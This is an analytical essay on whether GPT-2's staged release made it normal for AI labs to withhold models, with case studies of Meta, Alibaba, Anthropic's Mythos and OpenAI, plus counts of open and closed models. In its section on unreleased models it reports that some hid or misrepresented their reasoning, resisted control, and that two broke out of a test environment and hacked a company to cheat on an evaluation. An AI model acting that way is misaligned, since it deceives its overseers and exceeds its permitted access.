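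In the same essay, Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario was a leading laboratory training powerful models and keeping them for itself, however much it "rationalizes this activity in terms of responsibility and safety." Kitson contrasts Meta's closed model with similar remarks Zuckerberg made on a podcast. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, because Meta was offering customers hosted access to Muse Wonder and so was not keeping the model for itself. However, OpenAI could use the same defense for nearly everything it has sold since GPT-3.

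Even Muse Spark Open came with commercial restrictions. Lambert reports that a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate license to use the model in its products. The restrictions also cover the model's output, so it is unclear whether developers may train other models on it. Two months earlier, Zuckerberg had defended distillation, which relies on such training, as an important principle of open source.

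European law gave Meta a further reason to publish some models and not others. According to Kitson, the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. A company therefore benefits from the exemption if it opens a small model such as Glimmer, but gains little from it by opening a leading one.

### Did safety or business come first?

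The business changes came before the safety warning. Llama 4 failed in April 2025, Meta hired Wang in June, and Zuckerberg wrote his letter at the end of July. Tests of Muse Spark cannot have prompted the letter, because Meta said in April 2026 that it had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its AI systems from the ground up, so that work began at about the time Zuckerberg published the letter. Biological or other safety tests of the finished model could still have given Meta a new reason to withhold its weights in April, but Zuckerberg had announced the change of attitude the previous July.

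Zuckerberg's explanation for the return to openness also suggests a business motive. In August 2026, he wrote that Meta would resume releasing some open models now that "Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running." He did not say that Meta had solved a safety problem that had stopped it earlier. The simplest reading is that Meta paused its open releases while it rebuilt its laboratory and tried to catch up.

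Meta's finances had changed too. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that publishing weights didn't reduce the company's sales. By October 2026 Meta had an API and a programming tool with paying subscribers, and it had spent heavily on staff and data centers. It withheld the weights of its best model once it had customers for that model, as the market explanation predicts.

Meta has a reasonable defense. Zuckerberg had warned in 2024, when openness still suited the company and before Llama 4 failed, that more capable models might be unsafe to publish, so he did not invent the concern in 2025 to excuse a change of strategy.

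Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters that a company puts around a hosted one. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company therefore gave the open version additional safety training before publishing it and found that it met the thresholds in its safety framework. Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them. A careful developer might well offer a model through its own products first and publish the weights some months later.

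But the extra training does not seem to have been a major obstacle. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with this training added, and that the training lowered its score on an index of overall ability by only about one point. If so, Meta published an improved version of the model it had kept closed six months earlier. A determined person with the weights could also undo the training.

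The competition had changed more by October. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Criminals could already download better models, so Meta added less to the danger by publishing its own, and it also gave up less commercially. OpenAI had been in a similar position in November 2019, when it published the full GPT-2 after Salesforce had released a larger model. In both cases it is hard to tell whether the company released its model because the risk had fallen or because withholding it no longer brought much benefit.

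Meta most likely withheld Muse Spark mainly for business reasons, though it was probably also sincerely worried about future models in general. Safety is a more plausible reason for withholding Muse Wonder, which was nearly as good as the best models in the world, but Meta was also selling access to it.

The case fits the third step of the normalization claim, because Meta gave a safety reason for a policy that also served its business. It also supports the later steps better than GPT-4 or Google's publication rules do. Zuckerberg had spent years telling the public that open AI was good for society, and he would have looked foolish if he had just said that openness no longer served Meta's business. By citing safety, he could change the policy without abandoning the principle. How much this helped is uncertain. Lambert recalls that the 2025 letter drew a lot of criticism, and in 2026 Wang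 was willing to mention capability alongside safety.

Little connects this safety reason to GPT-2. Zuckerberg did not mention the model in either essay, and the danger he described in 2025 was superintelligence rather than fake news or spam. GPT-2 may have helped make such reasons familiar, but by 2025 he could have drawn them from many other sources, including his own remarks the year before.

### Alibaba's flagships

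Alibaba, which runs a large cloud computing business, has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers some of the strongest only as hosted services, as it did with Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, again without releasing the weights, and claimed that its performance rivaled that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

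Alibaba has a commercial motive for publishing some models and only hosting others. The free models can attract programmers to its cloud, where it can charge for the hosted ones. If it released the weights of its best model, customers could run it on a competitor's machines instead. Meta adopted much the same arrangement in October 2026, although it started from an advertising business rather than a cloud business.

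Alibaba's reason for withholding the weights of Qwen4-Max, if it gave one, is unclear. If it gave none, or cited only revenue, the case would support the market explanation, because a leading developer would have closed its best model without the excuse that GPT-2 is supposed to have provided. But Alibaba faces different regulators and a different press from Meta or OpenAI, so its silence would not prove that an American company could also have stayed silent about its reasons, particularly in 2020, when closed models were less common.

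Other developers have found ways to earn money from models while publishing the weights. Lambert reports that several prominent developers, including Meta, now set revenue limits in their licenses to claim a share of what large companies make by hosting their models. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has also tried requiring products to display its model's name, but Lambert finds that almost nobody complies with such terms. If companies cannot enforce these licenses, they will have a stronger commercial reason to withhold the weights of their best models.

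## Claude Mythos in 2026: withholding a whole model, with GPT-2 as the comparison

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that could use it to fix such flaws. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. Commentators also compared the two cases, some to defend Anthropic's caution and others to mock it.

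### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic sells hosted access to its Claude models and keeps the weights private, so nobody expected it to publish the weights of Mythos, but it withheld hosted access as well. In 2019 researchers complained that they could not download GPT-2. By 2026 most people expected only paid access to a new model. OpenAI had defended hosted access in 2020 as the safer option, but Anthropic thought even this was too risky until it had better safeguards.

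Anthropic set up a program called Project Glasswing for the organizations that got access. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

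Anthropic also published a long report on the model's abilities and risks, which it had never done for a model it was not selling generally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require it to withhold the model. Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic was using its own judgment. A company looking for a pretext would probably have preferred to say that its rules left it no choice.

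### The evidence in 2019 and in 2026

Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic described only flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. For many others it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known. Since about 99 percent of the flaws were unfixed, outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust.

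The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, so outsiders did not have to rely entirely on Anthropic. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, and it did so in three of its ten attempts.

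The simulated network had no one defending it, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into a well-protected one. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to a soccer forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Scientific American that many cybersecurity professors considered the model "pretty much more of the same". But later results supported Anthropic's main claim. Anthropic reported in its May update on Project Glasswing that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws.

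OpenAI had much less evidence to show in February 2019. It published samples of GPT-2's writing and a list of possible harms, and studies of how credible readers found the text came later. It is also easier to check whether a program can break into a computer than to check the harm from a fake news article, which depends on who reads it and what they do next.

In *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, Romero (2026) describes the decision about GPT-2 as "caution born out of ignorance" but argues that Anthropic knew exactly what its model could do. This is mostly right, although Anthropic knew more about the model's abilities than about how much harm attackers would manage to do with them.

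### Did GPT-2 make such warnings less believable?

GPT-2's staged release could also have made it harder to justify withholding later models, rather than normalizing the practice. OpenAI found no clear cases of misuse before it finished releasing GPT-2, and Sam Altman later regretted some of the company's language. People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm may be slower to believe later warnings.

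In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic. He accuses them of repeating one routine for seven years: "Scare, hype, release."

A forum discussion from June 2026, *GPT-2* (AbuAssar, 2026), suggests that others had become just as suspicious. One participant asked what a laboratory could say about a dangerous model that people would believe, and another thought convincing them was almost impossible. But the person who called the warning about Mythos a marketing gimmick also thought OpenAI's caution in 2019 had been fairer, because good machine-written text was then a complete unknown. That person's distrust of Anthropic therefore did not come from a belief that GPT-2 had been a false alarm.

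Others remembered GPT-2 but still believed Anthropic. The Decoder quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but that he expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted. Officials and banks also took the warning seriously. Within about ten days, German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks, and the Bank of England said that testing for AI risks had intensified.

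GPT-2 therefore seems to have given critics a convenient comparison without weakening the warning much where it mattered most. Many of them would have been suspicious anyway, because Anthropic was a large business with a new product. A few essays and forum posts are not enough to measure the comparison's effect, but researchers could measure it by surveying people about Mythos with and without a reminder of GPT-2.

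### Can the decision be traced to GPT-2?

The best evidence of a connection is that staff moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Clark had managed the policy side of GPT-2's release and told the US Congress in June 2019 that staged release was a prototype for responsible norms, according to The Decoder. In March 2026, a month before the Mythos announcement, he became head of a new Anthropic unit that studies AI's effects on society. Glasswing also resembles the research partnerships OpenAI set up for GPT-2.

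However, Anthropic did not mention GPT-2 when it announced Glasswing, and the security practice of responsible disclosure gave it another precedent. Anthropic had just found thousands of unfixed flaws, and it would have had good reason to give the software's makers a head start on fixing them even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full on the first day. Experience with GPT-2 may have made Anthropic's leaders more comfortable with withholding a model, but they did not need it to arrive at this plan.

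### What Anthropic stood to gain

Anthropic gained a lot of publicity. Swire called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else", and Marcus notes that the company's valuation jumped afterward. Anthropic did not entirely choose the timing, since a data leak had revealed the model's existence in March.

Romero answers the charge of marketing by arguing that Anthropic was leaving "a ton of money on the table" and must have had a good reason. But Anthropic was not giving up all its sales. Several partners were among the world's largest technology companies, and they could try the model free and then pay for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered it to other participants through their cloud services. Glasswing could work as a trial for valuable customers, although the restriction to cybersecurity limited how much they could buy.

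OpenAI suggested a less flattering reason for the delay, telling investors that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer the model widely, according to Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. OpenAI had an obvious interest in saying so, but The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that some US officials also believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

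That reply concerned a plan to add about 70 organizations, which requires far less computing power than serving the public. In June, when Anthropic released a model of this class to everyone, it warned that demand would be hard to predict. It planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then restore it once there was enough capacity. A shortage of computing power therefore affected the terms of the public release, and it may have meant that Anthropic gave up less by waiting in April. The shortage does not explain why Anthropic restricted its partners to cybersecurity.

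### The release two months later

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards. Anthropic cut its prices by 60 percent compared with Mythos Preview, to $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output.

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detected dangerous requests. When they flagged a request about hacking, or almost any request about biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Testers in an outside program spent more than 1,000 hours trying to defeat the safeguards and found no universal method, though the AI Security Institute made progress toward one.

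Marcus took the release as proof that the danger had been exaggerated, since Anthropic had merely "tacked some guardrails on". He also noted that it came just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told her that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

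Anthropic's account is more credible than Marcus allows. In April it said that it wanted to release models of this class eventually and would first test new safeguards on a less dangerous model. It then did roughly that. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have judged the safeguards ready in June if it had not had a share sale ahead.

One safeguard directly served Anthropic's business. At launch, Fable 5 secretly gave worse help to people building advanced language models. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* quotes the company as explaining that it did not want to speed up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without adequate precautions. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, so the company could have defended the measure as ordinary protection against rivals. Anthropic later dropped the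 secrecy, and Fable 5 now passes such requests to the weaker model and tells the user.

This fits the third step of the normalization claim more closely than the withholding of Mythos Preview does, but it does not resemble anything OpenAI did with GPT-2. Ben Thompson of Stratechery thinks Anthropic's safety reasons work because the company sincerely believes them. He calls the fit between Anthropic's principles and its profits "the most beautiful coincidence in the world." He sympathizes with the cynics but accepts that the cautious release of Mythos was justified.

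### When the government did the withholding

The US government delayed or restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. It had first intervened in the spring. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House opposed adding about 70 companies to Glasswing, citing concerns about computing power and security. By 2 June, Anthropic had worked with the government on a larger expansion to about 150 new organizations, which it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

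| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 12 June | Disables both after a government order | |
| Late June | | Updates GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected users |
| 26 June | | Limits GPT-5.6 to customers the government has cleared |
| 30 June | Government withdraws the order | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The order of 12 June required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

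Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. It argued that applying the directive's standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases.

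The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Altman told employees the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model."

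OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of GPT-5.6, and customers needed government clearance to use it (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The public got the model two weeks later. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them (Fortune, 2026).

Neither the normalization claim nor the market explanation accounts for these delays, because both companies wanted to sell their models and the government stopped them. But Anthropic's warning probably helped cause the delays, and a company can't count on controlling how officials use such a warning. Axios' source said officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability. Anthropic's model had become the standard for deciding when another company's model was dangerous.

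The blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* calls even these delays a coup for the industry, since customers would soon be able to buy something the government had thought nobody should have. The delays may have been good publicity, but Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales of its best model and had to apologize to its customers.

### The quieter release of GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI also had a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it at first limited to what Altman called trusted "cyber defenders" (Hart, *OpenAI’s new security model is for ‘critical cyber defenders’ only*). In late June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, OpenAI released an improved version and expanded its partnerships with organizations in several other countries. The new version scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8 percent for Mythos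 5. According to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model*, the new version attracted far less attention and little political resistance.

The article does not establish why the government treated the two companies so differently. It mentions reports of personal clashes between Anthropic and the administration, so the danger of the models may not have been the only reason for the June order.

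The comparison gives some support to those who accuse Anthropic of marketing, because OpenAI restricted a similar model without a dramatic announcement. However, Anthropic went first and needed many software makers to start fixing flaws quickly, so a loud warning was useful, and by June everyone concerned had heard it. OpenAI's decision also makes it harder to dismiss the danger as Anthropic's invention, since a competitor with good reason to sell its model widely restricted it too.

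OpenAI eventually lifted its restrictions on GPT-2, whereas Anthropic plans to extend its restrictions on hacking ability to future models. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a program that lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to current and new models with fewer safeguards. It said its Glasswing partners would move into the program.

### Models that may never be released

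In November 2026 the question changed from how long to delay a model to whether to release it at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some of the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

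Several Democratic politicians demanded action the same day. Representative Greg Casar called for oversight of the laboratories and said the public should hear directly from the employees, according to Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026). The warning came mainly from anonymous staff, some of whom feared their executives would put profits before safety. A warning about unreleased models could still be a form of boasting, but these employees had little obvious reason to promote products they did not want their employers to sell.

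If the companies keep these models to themselves, they will give up a lot of revenue. Romero treated lost revenue as a sign of sincerity for Mythos Preview, but it is a weaker sign when the company can use the model itself. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The company concluded that the model was not yet speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. By November, one of its mathematicians had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

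The better a model is at research, the more a company gains by keeping it private. The company can use it to build the next model, and rivals can't train their own systems on its answers. Thompson argues that when American laboratories release models, competitors, mostly in China, soon copy their abilities and offer them at lower prices. A company facing such competition might earn more in the long run by keeping a model private than by releasing it. Mills also reports a suggestion that companies could recover some of the lost revenue by selling products built with their best models without giving customers the models themselves.

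Withholding a model also does less to reduce the danger these employees describe. Anthropic was mainly worried that criminals would use Mythos Preview, which the company could prevent by refusing to sell it to them. A model that its own developers cannot control is also dangerous inside the company. Two of OpenAI's models had already broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

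Delays to training are better evidence of sincerity than a decision not to sell, because they also postpone the benefits of using the model internally. Neither company said how long its delays had been or would be. If either one stopped using a model it considered too dangerous to sell, it would give up the commercial advantage as well as the revenue.

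## What counts of open and closed models can show

People tend to remember the releases that caused arguments, so the best-known cases may not be typical. Several groups have counted open and closed models more broadly. Their figures show that the leading companies have become more secretive since 2019, but are much weaker evidence of why.

### Solaiman's survey of releases

Irene Solaiman was the lead author of OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and later joined Hugging Face. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* sorts prominent AI systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

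| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Some versions now, others later | GPT-2 |
| Hosted, through an app or website | Answers to prompts | Midjourney |
| Hosted, through an API | Answers, and sometimes further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Weights, but not every component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | BLOOM |

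Solaiman's charts classify each system by how its developer first released it, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it. The charts leave out updated versions of existing models and are not meant to be exhaustive.

Solaiman found that closed and limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly relatively open. More powerful models tended to be closed, especially at large companies. Google and DeepMind kept the most systems fully closed, while OpenAI most often allowed limited access.

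Solaiman had worked on the GPT-2 release, which may explain the choice of GPT-2 as the dividing line. Solaiman doesn't claim that GPT-2 caused the trend, and offers two other possible reasons for it. Powerful models may need more safeguards, and many large companies could now afford to build such models and keep them closed.

The survey also has very little data from before GPT-2, since it begins in 2018, barely a year before OpenAI's announcement. Few language models with more than six billion parameters existed before GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion. The charts therefore cannot show whether companies would have published models that large if OpenAI had never withheld GPT-2.

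Staged release itself did not become common. Solaiman describes one later attempt, in 2022, when Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later.

### Counts from 2024 to 2026

The most recent broad count is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a list of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI. Of 95 notable models from 2025, developers offered 45 through an API, the most common form of release. API-only releases have risen steadily since 2020, the year OpenAI launched GPT-3. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models and published it as open source for four. In 2020, developers open-sourced training code about as often as they withheld it.

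The proportion of closed models may have risen partly because companies now build more of the notable models. Companies produced 87 of them in 2025 and universities produced one, and the companies' share had grown steadily for a decade. If companies have always shared less than universities, this shift would have raised the proportion of closed models without any company changing its policy.

Other counts make the industry look more open. *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024) found 84 such models, although most had used less computation than the largest proprietary ones. The OECD's *AI openness* reports that more than half of the commercially available models in 2025 had open weights, but it counts a minor model the same as a leading one. A company can also release both open and closed models. OpenAI, for example, published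 the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025.

The growth in secrecy is therefore clearest among the most powerful models. Even there, secrecy protects only a short lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Code sharing in ordinary research papers followed a different course. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify AI research, reports the share of papers with public code at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. The share rose for several years, then fell at all five in 2025, though at two of them the decline began in 2023. GPT-2 evidently did not start a general decline in code sharing. The later decline fits the market explanation better, although many of the researchers work at universities and have no model to sell.

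Counts of papers also leave out the work that companies decide not to publish. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that company researchers have documented their experiments better than academics since 2018. However, the share of papers with a company author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. The papers that companies still publish may be mostly academic in character, so their documentation could improve even as companies become more secretive about commercial work.

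### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their main models. Researchers from Stanford and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. These cover the data, labor and computing used to build the model, the model itself, and what happens after its release.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) covered ten companies, whose average score was 37. In May 2024, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues assessed 14 companies, and the average rose to 58. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that it fell to about 41 for 13 companies in December 2025. Six companies appear in all three editions.

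| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 | 25 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 | −23 |

The averages are hard to compare because the method changed. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many disclosed new facts in them. In 2025 they rewrote the list, keeping only nine of the 100 questions unchanged. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from Stanford's research center CRFM, 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 74 percent in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers prepared.

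But some of the decline was real. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. Mistral fell from 55 points to 18 and switched from a flagship with open weights to a closed one. Meta lost 29 points in a year, partly because it published no technical report for its flagship, Llama 4, which still had open weights. Meta had therefore become more secretive about its methods before it withheld the weights of a leading model.

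The companies also stated reasons for withholding information. For 27 of the 100 items, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property." Google said it withheld how much computation it used because the figure could help competitors work out its approach and could help "bad actors" find weaknesses.

Anthropic had a strong reputation for caring about safety, yet it gave a plainly commercial reason for secrecy in its answers to a transparency questionnaire. This counts against the idea that companies needed to cite safety to justify secrecy. But few people read such answers, so Anthropic risked less by being frank there than it would have when announcing that it was withholding a model.

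The index also complicates the market explanation, because selling AI can reward openness about methods as well as secrecy. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM (95 points), Writer (72) and AI21 (66), all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers take on some of a model's risks and want to know how the developer built it.

Developers were most secretive about how much computation they had used for the models that had probably used the most. This fits the market explanation, because those models cost the most to build. It also fits a sincere concern about safety, because the same models are usually the most capable.

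### What researchers thought in 2019

The index and the later counts don't measure what researchers considered acceptable when OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) provide the best evidence on this in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least some of the questions. The survey ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version of GPT-2.

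The researchers asked how openly people should share different parts of their work. Of those asked about a general description of the methods, 84 percent chose the strictest of six answers, that authors must share it every time. Only 22 percent said the same of the trained model, though on average respondents still thought authors should be encouraged to share their models. Academics and company researchers did not differ significantly.

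These answers help explain why GPT-4's critics objected more to the undisclosed methods than to the unreleased weights. If the norm of releasing weights was already weak, OpenAI needed less of an excuse to withhold them in 2020 than the normalization claim implies.

The survey also gives some support to the claim's second step. Fifty-nine percent of respondents agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it, with 20 percent agreeing strongly. The hostility that greeted GPT-2 in February may therefore have come from a vocal minority, or opinion may have changed by the autumn. But the question described a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which is milder than withholding a model, so a respondent could have supported such reviews and still thought OpenAI was wrong.

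The survey cannot show whether GPT-2 changed anyone's mind, because nobody had asked the same questions about publishing before 2019. On a related question, 47 percent of researchers in 2016 wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, compared with 68 percent in 2019. However, the two surveys defined AI safety differently, and other events in those three years could have affected the answers. Respondents in 2019 were also more likely to be academics than the people who did not reply.

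### How the same curve can have two causes

A chart that shows models becoming more closed after 2019 cannot by itself establish that GPT-2's staged release normalized secrecy. The size and training cost of the leading models, the funding of the companies and the commercial value of the results all rose during the same years, and any of these changes could have produced the same trend.

Suppose ten companies each build one model a year. The second company's model is worth twice as much as the first's, the third's three times as much, and so on up to the tenth. Each company gains its model's full value by keeping it closed, but secrecy also drives away staff and brings bad press. It closes the model only if the value outweighs that harm.

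In world A, GPT-2's staged release has no effect. Secrecy always costs $10 million, and models become much more valuable. In world B, models gain value more slowly, but the release gives companies an accepted excuse for secrecy, which makes it cheaper. The table gives the value of the first company's model, followed by the cost of secrecy.

| Year | World A: value, cost | World B: value, cost | Models closed in either world | Models closed in world B without GPT-2 |
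|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $1m, $10m | $1m, $10m | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | $2m, $10m | $1m, $5m | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | $5m, $10m | $2m, $4m | 8 | 5 |
| 2024 | $10m, $10m | $4m, $4m | 9 | 8 |

In 2020, for example, the models in world A are worth $2 million, $4 million and so on up to $20 million. Five are worth more than the $10 million cost of secrecy, so five companies close their models. In world B the models are worth only $1 million to $10 million, but secrecy costs $5 million, so five companies again close theirs. Someone who counted closed models would get 0, 5, 8 and 9 in both worlds and could not tell which world they were in.

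The last column shows what would happen in world B if secrecy still cost $10 million. GPT-2 accounts for all five closed models in 2020, three of the eight in 2022 and only one of the nine in 2024. Its effect nearly disappears as the models become more valuable, so a count from 2025 or 2026 is unlikely to show it, even if GPT-2 once made a large difference.

Researchers can estimate training costs and revenue, and it could help a little to check whether companies closed their models earlier than expected from those estimates. But only a few companies build the largest models, and they copy one another, so there are few independent decisions to compare. Nobody has measured how much secrecy harms a company, which is what GPT-2's staged release is supposed to have changed.

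### Comparisons that would help

A useful comparison would match models of similar size, date and commercial value from companies that accepted the safety justification for closing models and companies that rejected it. The justification probably mattered if the companies that rejected it stayed open longer, and probably made little difference if both groups closed their models at about the same time. But a company's business can determine its view of the justification. Meta argued against it while advertising paid for its models, so simply comparing Meta with OpenAI would mix the effect of the justification with that of the business.

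Researchers could also study fields where AI was valuable but few people thought it dangerous, such as weather forecasting or speech recognition. If companies in those fields stopped publishing weights and methods as their products became profitable, fears about misuse would not explain the change. AlphaFold 3 is fairly close to such a case, although *Nature*'s editor did raise biosecurity concerns.

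The effect of secrecy on hiring is easier to test directly. Researchers could repeat the 2019 survey and describe a company that withholds a model, telling some respondents that the reason is possible misuse and others that it is competition, then ask whether they would work there and for how much money. If respondents told about misuse were much more willing to work there, or would accept much lower pay, that would support the claim that citing safety makes it easier for secretive companies to hire today. It would not show how large the effect was in 2020, when AI researchers had seen far fewer closed models.
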